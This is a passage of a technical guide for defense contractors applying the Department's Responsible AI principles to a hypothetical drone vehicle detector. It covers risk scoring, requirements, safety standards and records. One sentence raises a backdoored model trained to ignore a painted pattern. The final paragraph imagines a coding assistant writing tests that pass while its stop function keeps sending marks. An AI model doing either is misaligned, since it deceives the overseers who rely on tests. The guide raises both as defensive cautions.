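The Toolkit's method for comparing risks is in CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. Its questions are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria", so a good score doesn't authorize a project to proceed. Nor do they replace an authorization to operate, a government official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a military network. If the risks remain above the limits the decision maker has set, the guide says only that the project should escalate the fielding decision.

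The team begins by sorting risks into six factors: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The guide recommends addressing data risks first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation, because faults in the earlier items spoil the later ones. If the labelling firm confused two kinds of truck, improving the model's security or adding computing power will not correct the labels.

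The team then rates each risk's consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, and its probability as very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (81 and above). A matrix turns the two ratings into a score. In CDAO's worked example, an extreme consequence that is likely scores 12, and the score falls to 4 once a mitigation has made the event very unlikely. Both scores are consistent with multiplying two scales that run from 1 to 4. The team scores every risk again after mitigation and adds up the scores for each factor. One illustrative set of limits from CDAO requires every risk to score below 6, each factor to total less than 30, and the risk of harm to people and the environment to be zero, a condition that few systems that help to find targets could meet.

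Applied to the vehicle detector, this method gives different scores depending on which event the team rates. Suppose the team rates a missed vehicle as a major consequence, worth 3. The detector has a 30 percent chance of missing a single vehicle in forest, which counts as "unlikely", so the score is 2 × 3 = 6. But a drone that passes five such vehicles has an 83 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵, if the misses are independent). That is "very likely", so the score is 4 × 3 = 12. Both calculations are correct, so the team has to write down which event it scored and keep to it. Otherwise, the score can halve without any change in the product.

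The scoring has other weaknesses. "Very unlikely" covers both one-in-five and one-in-a-million chances, which is a serious loss of detail for software that examines thousands of images a day. Total scores also grow with the number of risks listed, so a thorough team looks worse than a careless one. The scores are reasonable for deciding what to work on first within a project, but I would not trust them to compare two projects.

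DAGR also has a rule for cases where one system depends on another. Suppose a patrol-planning tool uses the detector's confirmed marks, and the team judges the strength of this dependency at 30 percent. If the detector's remaining operational risks total 10, the planning tool's operational total rises by 3. If each system affects the other, the team repeats the calculation in the other direction with a separate percentage. The percentages are judgments, so the resulting totals are less exact than they look.

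Risks can also combine within one system, and separate scores don't show this. The detector marked 60 civilian trucks as military vehicles in 20 flights. If operators confirm wrong marks as often in the field as they did in the replay, about 22 of those trucks, or roughly one per flight, will be reported to the intelligence officer as confirmed military vehicles. The program office should see that figure alongside the scores.

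### The generative AI version

In December 2024 CDAO released a second version of the Toolkit for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It puts into practice an earlier Department memorandum on the risks of such systems. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it keeps the structure and much of the content of the original, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. It also has a prescreening guide to help teams decide whether generative AI is the right technology for their need.

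The vehicle detector doesn't generate anything, so the original version of the Toolkit is enough. That would change if the company added a language model to summarize each flight, because the model might describe a convoy that the detector never marked. The prescreening guide is useful for deciding whether to add one. A fixed template that lists the confirmed marks, with times and places, might serve the intelligence officer just as well, and it could not add a convoy that the detector hadn't marked.

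### Whether the Toolkit is still alive

The Toolkit was still online in 2026 and shows signs of maintenance. CDAO now describes it as a way to apply the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so someone has edited the page since the Department changed its name in September 2025. CDAO also promises continuous updates and offers access at two security levels. In the undated slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson, the Department's Chief of Responsible AI, describes a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that shows only the most essential questions, and a portal where projects can share tools and documents. Johnson also lists links to outside standards, including MIL-STD-882E on system safety and IEEE 7000 on ethical concerns in design.

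The questions exist in two wordings. The one in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, apparently the later, refers teams to the military's general Joint Risk Analysis Methodology instead of DAGR. It drops a suggested procedure for ethical trade-offs, the mention of "moral injuries" and a list of risks that included civil rights and bias. It adds questions about data privacy and about getting an authorization to operate, and it makes clear that vendor oversight covers all vendors, not just those who supply algorithms. Both wordings include the statements of concern and the questions about error rates in unusual cases. A contractor would do much the same engineering under either, but the later wording does less to prompt thought about people outside the military.

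The number of projects that use the Toolkit is unknown. The web application stores no answers, so CDAO can't use it to count completed assessments. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO's office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO that another CDAO branch plans to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools across the Department, which suggests that they expect the tools to remain in use. A contractor should ask the program office which version it accepts, then save both the questions and the answers, since the exported file is the only copy.

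### Other methods

The Toolkit builds on several older sources, as CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* acknowledges. The closest to a contractor's work is *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice* (2021), from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment, with a worksheet for each. In planning, the team defines the task, a performance measure and a baseline, checks who owns the data, identifies the users, considers possible harms and decides how to return to an earlier system if the new one fails. The worksheets are much shorter than SHIELD, so a small supplier that finds the Toolkit overwhelming could reasonably start with them and use the Toolkit's questions to fill the gaps.

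Australia's approach relies more on the contract. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report by Devitt, Gan, Scholz and colleagues, proposes three increasingly demanding tools. The country's Defence Science and Technology Group published the report, but it is not official policy. The first tool is a checklist that covers the military context, the decisions the AI supports, the role of the human operator, and the experts and tests the project needs. The second is an ethical risk matrix that records each risk with the action to take, the person responsible and the progress so far. For larger projects, the contractor also delivers a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, which sets out how it will manage these risks over the life of the contract. Unlike a voluntary web assessment, the plan gives the customer a document to review and reject.

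Published accounts of suppliers working this way are rare. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues published one in 2022, in a journal article also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. It describes Athena AI, a decision-support system that helps military users recognise people and places protected by the laws of war, such as hospitals. The developers worked with legal and ethics specialists during development instead of asking for a review at the end. The product reflects legal and ethical concerns, since it looks for both possible targets and what a commander must not attack. But the article is a short reflection from inside the project, and it can't show how much of this came from the method and how much from the product's original purpose. Its authors include Bornstein, who led the company, and Devitt, the lead author of the method. The article is good evidence that a supplier can do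 this work, though it offers only weak evidence of how much the work improved the product.

Britain has gone further in making assessment compulsory for its own officials. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, to put its five AI principles into practice. JSP 936 requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, and it requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Because it is an internal directive, it applies to suppliers through their contracts. A company selling the vehicle detector in Britain should expect its customer to ask for evidence about training data, test results and known limits, because the ministry's team can't complete its assessment without that evidence.

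### How assessments go wrong

Many teams start using the Toolkit too late. CDAO lets a project adopt it at any stage and advises the project to review the earlier ones, but says the Toolkit is more powerful when used from the start. If the vehicle detector's team first asks about forest after the labelling subcontract has ended, it has to pay for a new subcontract or delay the delivery. The cheapest remaining option is a line in the manual telling operators not to rely on the software over forest, even though the Army wanted to use it there.

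Another common mistake is to give the whole assessment to one person. Johnson and Hanna recognise that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, and the Toolkit allows one person to fill several roles. That may be unavoidable in a company of five, but an engineer who has never watched an operator work is unlikely to write the third statement of concern. Filtering questions by role causes a milder version of the same problem. If the data scientist sees only the questions about trucks and the interface designer only those about operators, neither may notice that the two risks compound each other. The two should review the finished list together, with at least one operator in the room.

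Companies can also mistake a completed assessment for approval, even though an honest assessment may show that a product isn't ready. Pryon, which sells AI software, tells federal readers in a blog post that the Toolkit helps agencies evaluate whether a project follows the Responsible AI framework "and is thus suitable for deployment". This overstates the Toolkit's role, because the process is voluntary and its risk guide says it isn't meant for go/no-go decisions.

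The most serious mistake is to leave a concern unconnected to any requirement. The exported PDF may record the concern that operators confirm marks without looking, but the testers work from the requirements, and the contract's only figure is for marking 90 percent of vehicles in daylight. Nobody will test whether operators check the marks, and the company can deliver on time without fixing the problem. Each statement of concern therefore needs an identifier, an owner and the number of the requirement that deals with it. If the program office decides to accept the risk instead, the worksheet should include the reason and the name of the official who accepted it.

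## Turning a principle into requirements that can be checked

A concern on a worksheet changes the product only when someone turns it into a requirement, which states what the system must do and under which conditions, in a form that a tester can check. Engineers move from a principle to a concern, a requirement, a measure and finally a verification method. For the vehicle detector, the principle "equitable" leads to the concern that the software misses vehicles in forest. The requirement sets a minimum detection rate in forest, the measure is the share of vehicles found, and the verification method is a test on labelled video.

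### Why nobody can verify "the system shall be equitable"

Suppose the contract contained that sentence. In the early test, the detector found 94 percent of vehicles in open country and farmland but only 70 percent in forest. The company could say it had complied because the forest figure had been lower a month earlier. The program office could say that a 24-point gap is inequitable. More testing would not settle the argument, since both sides accept the numbers. The official wording, "minimize unintended bias", would not settle it either, because any bias above zero could be smaller, so no test result would show that the company had met the requirement.

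A checkable requirement has to specify what to compare, under which conditions, and what result is good enough. Say a contract sets a single detection rate, for daylight, for software that finds military vehicles from the air, and the Army now wants to use it over several kinds of terrain, by day and by night. The program office and the company replace that rate with this requirement: "The software shall mark at least 90 percent of military vehicles in each of six conditions: desert, forest and town, by day and by night."

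The most important word is "each", because a detector that finds 96 percent of vehicles in five conditions and 60 percent in forest at night averages exactly 90 percent, and would pass a requirement written for the average. The requirement also sets a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates, because the company could equalise the rates by making the detector worse in the desert.

The percentage also matters because a learned detector will always miss some vehicles. Engineers can write that a conventional program "shall" do something and treat every exception as a fault, but requirements for a learned detector have to include a rate. NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command, also advises that expectations of an AI system need to define a likelihood of success.

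The new sentence is still ambiguous. The parties have to agree which vehicle types count, how much of a vehicle must be visible through the trees, and whether a village in the desert counts as desert or town. They should do this before agreeing on a price. The company's 60,000 training images show no towns, so it will have to buy or collect images that do.

### The traceability matrix

Engineers record the chain in a table called a traceability matrix. The example below, for the vehicle detector, has one row for each principle. The figures are invented, and a real matrix would have many more rows.

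| No. | Principle and concern | Requirement | Measure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Responsible: operators may confirm marks without looking | Trained operators shall reject at least 45 of 50 deliberately wrong marks | Wrong marks rejected in replayed video (now 32 of 50) | Test with Army operators |
| R2 | Equitable: the detector may work well only in some settings | The software shall mark at least 90 percent of military vehicles in each of six conditions | Share found, separately for each condition | Test on labelled video |
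| R3 | Traceable: nobody may be able to investigate a wrong mark | For any mark, the company shall identify the software version and its training images and labelling instructions within two working days | Marks traced, out of 20 that the government picks | Demonstration, then inspection of the records |
| R4 | Reliable: the detector may mark civilian trucks | Each release shall mark no more than 5 percent of civilian vehicles | Share of civilian vehicles marked | Test, repeated for each release |
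| R5 | Governable: wrong marks may keep appearing after the operator stops the software | The software shall add no new marks more than 2 seconds after a stop command | Longest delay over repeated stops | Test, including in heavy traffic |

The remaining common method is analysis, which uses a calculation instead of a trial. For example, engineers can calculate from the camera's resolution how many pixels a truck covers at 1,500 metres, and whether that gives the detector enough detail.

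The "responsible" row was the hardest to write, because the principle is about the judgment of military personnel and the company sells software. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has similar wording about "appropriate levels of human judgment" but excludes systems that are not weapons. R1 instead measures what operators do with the product. An operator who rejected every mark would score 50 out of 50, so a companion requirement should add correct marks to the same replay and set a minimum share that operators must confirm. Because the Army supplies the operators, the company should also insist that the requirement state their training and the length of their shift.

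R3 covers only part of "traceable". The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022) divides that principle into transparent methods, transparent data, auditability and clear documentation, and each could have its own row. R5 needs a rule on when the two seconds start. If the software runs on the drone and the radio link is slow, the limit is much harder to meet when counted from the operator's click than from when the command arrives. R5 also leaves the old marks on the screen, which the parties may not want.

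A reviewer can read the matrix from left to right to find concerns that have no requirement and requirements that have no test. The reviewer can also read it from right to left to find tests and features that serve no stated purpose, which the company may be able to drop. When a requirement changes, its row shows which tests the company must repeat.

### When most of the marks are wrong

How strict R4 is in practice depends on what share of the vehicles below the drone are military. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. The detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of the civilian ones as military, so it meets both R2 and R4.

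| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 marks the operator sees, or 28 percent, are correct. The share of correct marks is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the share of vehicles that are military. When *p* is small, even a low false alarm rate produces more wrong marks than correct ones, because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones.

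The trial flights did not show this, because only 60 of their 400 marks, or 15 percent, were on civilian trucks. The same detector would produce that result if about 23 percent of the vehicles were military, as they might be near a training range. Every test report should therefore include the mix of vehicles, and the program office should recalculate the share of correct marks for the places where it plans to fly.

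Better detection would barely help, because even if the detector found all 20 military vehicles, only 29 percent of its marks would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would make 66 percent of them right. If the program office wants at least half the marks to be right, 19 correct marks allow at most 19 wrong ones among the 980 civilian vehicles, a false alarm rate of 1.9 percent. R4 should have been based on that calculation instead of a round number.

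The display needs a requirement too. If it shows "95%" beside each mark, an operator will assume that the mark is 95 percent likely to be right, when the true figure is 28 percent. The program office could require that any confidence figure on the screen match how often the marks are correct. For example, of the marks that show 80 percent, between 75 and 85 percent should prove correct in test video with a realistic mix of vehicles.

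The display can also show the operator why a classification is uncertain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an example for a submarine's periscope. A classifier gives a whaling ship a score of 28 percent for a civilian class and 20 percent for a military one. The proposed screen warns the officer and highlights the harpoon, the part of the image behind the military score, so the officer can see the mistake. The paper presents a design with one hand-picked image, so it shows that the display is feasible but not that officers make better decisions with it.

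The other consequence is workload. If the drone passes 1,000 vehicles in an hour and a careful check takes 20 seconds, the operator spends about 23 minutes of that hour checking marks, 16 of them on civilian vehicles. Marks also come in bursts, and 15 in one minute over a town would take five minutes to check. A requirement could limit the display to two new marks a minute, with the rest held in a queue. The company should then measure R2 using only the marks that reach the operator while the vehicle is still in view. Otherwise, the test won't count vehicles that were missed because their marks were still in the queue.

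R1 and R4 reinforce each other. In the earlier replay, operators confirmed 36 percent of the wrong marks. At that rate, they would confirm about 18 of the 49 civilian vehicles here. If they also confirmed all 19 military vehicles, nearly half of the intelligence officer's list would be civilian. Meeting R1 would cut that share to about 20 percent, and also lowering false alarms to 1 percent would cut it to about 5 percent.

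### IEEE 7000: starting from people's values

The concerns in the matrix came from the project team. IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, starts instead with the people a system will affect. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how it works. Both helped write the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

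The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions. What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it? How would it affect those people's character over time? Which personal principles that the team would want society to keep does it affect? From the answers, the team identifies core values and concrete ways the system could support or harm each one. Company leaders and stakeholders rank the values, considering the law and existing ethical guidelines. The team then turns each value into an "ethical value requirement", asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and writes a technical or organisational control for each threat. A numbered Value Register links all of these, much as the matrix does.

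For the vehicle detector, one value might be the safety of people who live under the flight path. An ethical value requirement could be that no vehicle goes on the intelligence officer's list until a person has examined it closely. The threat is that a hurried operator will skip this step. One control is a confirm button that stays locked until the operator has opened the close-up view. Another control, which software can't provide, is for the Army to assign enough operators.

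Spiekermann and Winkler warn teams not to begin with a ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna examined a system that tracked elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of principles named privacy as the main issue. Those who instead went to the shop and talked to customers found that the customers cared most about getting help. This counts against starting with the Department's five principles. A contractor can't ignore them, but it can interview operators and analysts first, then match their concerns to the principles. An operator might say that after a year of checking marks, nobody in the unit can find a hidden vehicle unaided.

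The method requires suppliers to give access to their systems, which many refuse. The technology chief of a UNICEF platform estimated that it changed 80 to 85 percent of "how you design a system", though he would use it again. Military teams can't easily invite the villagers to a workshop. Most of the evidence comes from case studies by the method's own developers. One found 54 possible harms to values in a telemedicine service, which is good evidence that the method identifies concerns but doesn't show that the finished products were better.

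The method fits learned software badly where it assumes that designers can build a value into a particular feature. That works for the locked button, but the detector's model contains no rule about farm trucks. Engineers can only change the training data, retrain and measure again, and the next version may behave differently. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) offers a way round this by applying the method to a career-counselling chatbot and looking for conflicts with users' values in actual conversations. A detector team could do the same with a sample of wrong marks. It would still have to measure each requirement separately, since *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists measuring how ethical a system is among the difficulties of the approach.

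### MIL-STD-882E: starting from accidents

Defense engineers are more likely to know MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It describes a process in which the contractor and the program office identify hazards, rate them, reduce the risks and verify the reductions. An official with the proper authority then accepts whatever risk remains. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind the contractor.

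The process rates each possible accident, or "mishap", by severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could partially disable someone for life or hospitalize three people. Marginal and negligible mishaps cause lesser injuries or losses.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
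| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A strike on a farmer's truck that had been wrongly marked would be catastrophic. Its risk would be rated medium even if it were "improbable", which generally means a probability below one in a million. Only eliminating the hazard would remove that rating. This is far more demanding than CDAO's risk guide, whose lowest probability band extends to 20 percent.

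The standard also ranks the remedies, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard by design, reducing it by design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction in the manual not to trust the detector when it is used over forest would therefore be a poor remedy by itself.

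Software gets separate treatment, because engineers can't estimate its probability of failure from historical data as they can for a pump. They assign each function to one of five control categories:

1. autonomous: the software controls something dangerous and nobody can intervene in time;
2. semi-autonomous: people or independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays;
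3. redundant fault tolerant: a person must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist;
4. influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap;
5. no safety impact.

The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. For a catastrophic hazard, category 3 software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing. Software in categories 1 and 2 also needs its code analyzed.

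The standard's code analysis requirement is where it fits learned software worst. The code that runs a neural network can be short and correct even when the network itself, a large set of learned numbers, confuses trucks with tanks. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) concludes that completing all the required tasks for a machine learning function would likely be impossible. The Navy safety engineers advise giving the software less control, so that a catastrophic hazard falls into category 3 and the code analysis no longer applies.

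That's sensible advice if the safeguards are real. Category 3 assumes several independent safeguards. The vehicle detector seems to fit, since it informs critical decisions and an operator checks every mark, but the operator is its only safeguard and may well confirm a wrong mark. A safety engineer could reasonably argue for category 2 until the product meets R1 and has a further check, such as a second analyst, because category 3 would reduce the company's paperwork while the danger stayed the same.

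The idea of failure is also a problem, because the detector can miss a truck under trees when nothing has broken. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024), who works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, recommends supplementing the standard with system-theoretic process analysis. This method looks for hazards in how people and machines control each other. The team lists the losses to avoid, draws who controls what, and asks how each action could be unsafe: if it doesn't happen, if it does, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too briefly. The team then looks for the causes and writes requirements and test cases.

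An operator who fails to confirm a mark could leave an army truck hidden, and one who confirms a mark wrongly could endanger a farmer. Confirming a mark ten minutes late could send a patrol to a place the truck has left, so the team might add a requirement that old marks expire. All three errors can happen without a software fault. Mutuel considers the method promising but not a complete solution.

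Other engineers are also filling the gap. Nagy's *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022) sets out 14 checking tasks for AI over five stages of development and puts nine of them in a development plan that the contractor delivers. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus look to a process that European civil aviation bodies designed for machine learning.

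The Department is revising the standard slowly. A September 2023 change added civilian harm, and DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group then found 62 gaps. Mutuel expected a successor, MIL-STD-882F, to cover AI among other subjects. The 2023 text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), appears to be the latest edition, but a contractor has to follow the edition its contract cites.

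A project that already uses the standard can build its matrix with little extra work, because the standard's hazard tracking system has fields for causes, requirements, mitigations, verification methods and who accepted the risk. The team only has to add a column for the principle and rows for concerns that aren't about accidents, such as R3.

### Three meanings of "equitable"

R2 treats "equitable" as even performance across conditions. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB similarly treat the principle as part of reliability, since biased training data leads to wrong results. Under this reading, the engineer divides the conditions of use into groups, sets a minimum performance level for each and tests them separately. The engineer repeats this work when the conditions change. In an example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a detector may be rightly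 biased towards one region's woodland camouflage but need adjustment when the military moves it to another region.

Many people understand the word as fairness to groups of people. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) connects the principle with fairness and non-discrimination. Its examples include software that helps the military decide on promotions or identify service members whose health may end their careers. The engineer would compare error rates between groups, such as the shares of healthy men and healthy women whom the software wrongly flags. This requires data on group membership, and somebody must decide which type of error matters most.

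The vehicle detector can also be unfair to groups, though R2 would not reveal it. Suppose the detector falsely marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles in one district and 8 percent in another with the same traffic, because people in the second district drive old army-style trucks. The average is 5 percent, so the detector meets R4, but drivers in the second district are four times as likely to appear on an operator's screen. The team can't see anyone's ethnicity or religion from the air, and shouldn't try to, but it can set a limit on false marks for each common type of civilian vehicle and check the results by district.

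The Unbiased AI Principles in the 2026 procurement rules are about ideological slant in language models, so there is nothing to test in the vehicle detector. If the company added a language model to write reports, an engineer could prepare several hundred pairs of questions that differ only in the party or cause they mention. The requirement might be that refusal rates for the two sides differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The test would detect uneven treatment, but a model that treats both sides alike could still give slanted answers to questions with no natural opposite.

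The 2020 wording, "unintended bias", is broad enough to include both uneven performance and unfairness to groups. A model could pass every test of political neutrality and still have either problem. The team should write its chosen meaning into the matrix. For the vehicle detector, it should adopt both R2 and the limit for each type of civilian vehicle, because missed army trucks endanger soldiers and false marks endanger civilians.

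### Standard definitions or tailored ones

Disagreements like this led Emelia Probasco of CSET to argue in 2022 that the Department's terms lack standard definitions. She pointed out that "reliable" combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately, and leaves out consistency over time. A program that recognises missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time when new might later do so only 98 percent of the time, and mistake some buses for missile carriers.

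Probasco proposed that the Department borrow terms from the draft AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Department would keep "responsible" and "traceable", which reflect military command and training. It would replace "reliable" with "reliability", "governable" with "safe" and "equitable" with "managing bias", and add terms such as accuracy, robustness and privacy. The White House's 2026 memorandum has since defined reliability and robustness in nearly the same words as the NIST draft.

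The opposing view is that principles must be tailored to each system. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB cite the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who rejects a one-size-fits-all approach and distinguishes between support work, non-violent operations against an adversary, and combat. A false alarm rate that is harmless in a supply forecast could be deadly in a detector. Spiekermann and Winkler's shop study also favours tailoring. But tailoring can become an excuse for never committing to a number. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB ask for "high detection probabilities" and "adequate false alarm rates", which are too vague to test.

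The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps in turning a principle into a requirement. Probasco accepts that the right trade-offs depend on the use, and NIST defines reliability as performing "as required" under "given conditions", which each project must specify for itself. The Department could still usefully standardise the measures. For example, two companies bidding to supply the vehicle detector could each promise 90 percent detection but calculate it differently. One might count a truck as found if the software marks it in any frame of the video, while the other might count the percentage of frames in which the software marks it. A truck marked in 60 of 100 frames would score 100 percent under the first method and 60 percent under the second. Until a common definition exists, the program office should put its own counting rule in the solicitation,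 and a bidder who doesn't find one should ask for it before promising a detection rate.

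## Building records and operator control into the design

Requirement R3 gives the company two working days to trace any of the vehicle detector's marks back to a software version, its training images and its labelling instructions. Collecting records after a complaint would be too late, so the designers have to plan them before the first flight. Suppose a patrol stops a farmer because the detector marked the farmer's truck as military and an operator confirmed the mark. An investigator will want to know what the operator saw and did, which software was running, and why it misidentified the truck. The records that answer these questions are the data card, the model card, the version history and the flight log.

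### What each record must hold

For the detector's 60,000 training images, the data card should give the source and date of each batch, the cameras and heights, the licence, and the number of images for each terrain, time of day and vehicle type. A reader would then see the shortage of forest and town images. The card should also give the labelling firm's name, its instructions and a measured error rate. The company can measure this in a few days by having a second person relabel 600 images without seeing the first labels. If the two disagree on 24 images, the disagreement rate is 4 percent. If 15 of those involve the same two trucks, the instructions are probably unclear.

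The card should also explain how the company separated training images from test images. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if the company shuffles all its frames and sets aside a tenth for testing, the model will have trained on near-copies of the test images and its score will be too high. The company can avoid this by putting all the frames from each flight in either the training set or the test set.

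A model card describes the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), and recommended giving results for each relevant group or condition instead of a single average. The detector's card should state the intended vehicle types and heights, the detection rate in each of the six conditions, the false alarm rate for each common civilian vehicle, and the mix of vehicles in the test. It should also list untested conditions, such as snow. The test software should fill in the figures, because an engineer typing them by hand can easily put the results for version 2.3 on the card for version 2.4.

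Version control keeps every past state of a file, with a note of who changed it and when. Software teams routinely use it for code, but data and weights are often too large for the same tools. A common solution is to store each large file once and refer to it by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Each release then has a list of hashes for its code, weights, images, labels, labelling instructions and settings. Teams often forget the settings. If a technician lowers the confidence needed for a mark from 0.6 to 0.4, the operator will see more marks even though the weights haven't changed.

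The company should keep the weights instead of relying on retraining the model to reproduce them. Parallel processors may do the calculations in a slightly different order each time, so the same images can produce slightly different weights. These records let the investigator check whether the training set included similar trucks and how the company labelled them, but they usually can't show why the model mistook this truck for a military one.

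The log covers what happened in flight. For the farmer's truck, it might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | Version 2.3 marks an army truck with a score of 0.71 and saves the position and video frame |
| 10:02:14 | The mark joins the display queue behind seven others |
| 10:05:50 | The mark appears on the operator's screen |
| 10:05:53 | The operator confirms it without opening the close-up |
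| 10:05:54 | The mark reaches the intelligence officer's list |

Many logs would record only when the software made the mark and when the operator confirmed it. From those two times, the investigator would conclude that the operator spent more than three and a half minutes on the decision. It actually took three seconds, and the truck had probably moved on by then. The drone and the ground station also need synchronized clocks. If the drone's clock runs five seconds fast, a mark can seem to reach the screen before the software made it.

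A log of marks has no entry for a vehicle the software missed, so the unit must keep the video too. At 5 megabits a second, an eight-hour flight takes up 18 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Protecting the video costs more, because together with the log it reveals where the Army was looking and what it failed to see. Operators will also learn what the log records. If the unit disciplines people for confirming marks without opening the close-up, some will open it for half a second, and the log will make their checks look more careful than they were.

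### Models bought from another company

The company could instead buy a general vision model and tune it with its own 60,000 images. If the supplier treats its training data and methods as trade secrets, the company could complete the cards for its own work but would have to leave most of the model's history blank.

The Air Force has run into this problem. In a response to GAO's survey, it complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the October GAO report. Each of the 10 components surveyed reported on only one use of AI, so the complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. In its work on federal AI purchases, GAO also notes concerns that vendors may be training models on flawed data.

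One option is to write access into the supplier's contract. Few suppliers will hand over their training data, and some probably couldn't list all of it. They are more likely to agree to summarize their sources, keep the model version fixed and give notice of changes. They might also accept escrow, in which a third party holds the weights and documents and releases them if the supplier goes out of business or an investigator needs them. Negotiating access raises the price and can take months, and a small contractor may not offer the supplier enough business to get it.

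Testing the model from outside requires much less cooperation. The company runs it on labelled video and measures the errors. It should film new video, because any public image may be in the supplier's secret training data, and models do better on images they have trained on. Filming and labelling are expensive, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Testing can also miss deliberate sabotage. If someone had trained the model to ignore vehicles with a certain painted pattern, tests on ordinary video would not reveal it.

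The program office can also limit the model's use. For example, it could use the model only to sort recorded video after a flight, when analysts have time to check the results, but the Army would lose the live marking it wanted. It could also show a mark only when both the bought model and a second detector, trained on documented images, make it. Suppose each finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian ones. If their errors are independent, together they will wrongly mark only 0.25 percent of civilian vehicles, but they will find just 81 percent of military vehicles and fail R2. In practice, the two would probably make many of the same mistakes, so both rates would fall less.

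Replacing the purchased model gives the fullest records but usually costs the most. The company can train its own model, though 60,000 images may be too few to match the purchased model's performance. It can instead start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The company can inspect such a model more closely, but many developers of open-weight models keep the training data secret.

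For live marking, the company should at least insist on a fixed version of the model and test it from outside. This gives evidence that the model is "reliable" but does not make it "traceable", because that principle covers data sources and design procedures. If the program office accepts this gap, the worksheet of concerns should list it as an accepted risk.

### Code written by AI

The company also needs records of any AI its engineers use to write software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for this. It applies to the Department's components, so it binds a contractor only through the contract. It excludes software funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype of the detector may therefore be exempt for two years, but once the Army decides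 to field it, the company may need records it never kept.

The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds the developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code, including automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) reads the accountability rule as suggesting that staff may have to answer for failures.

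The rule on tests is especially useful. Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to write both the detector's stop function and its tests. If the assistant takes "stop" to mean hiding the marks on the screen, the code will hide them and the tests will check that they are hidden. The tests will pass even though the software keeps sending marks elsewhere. A reviewer who compares the code and the tests with the requirement has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

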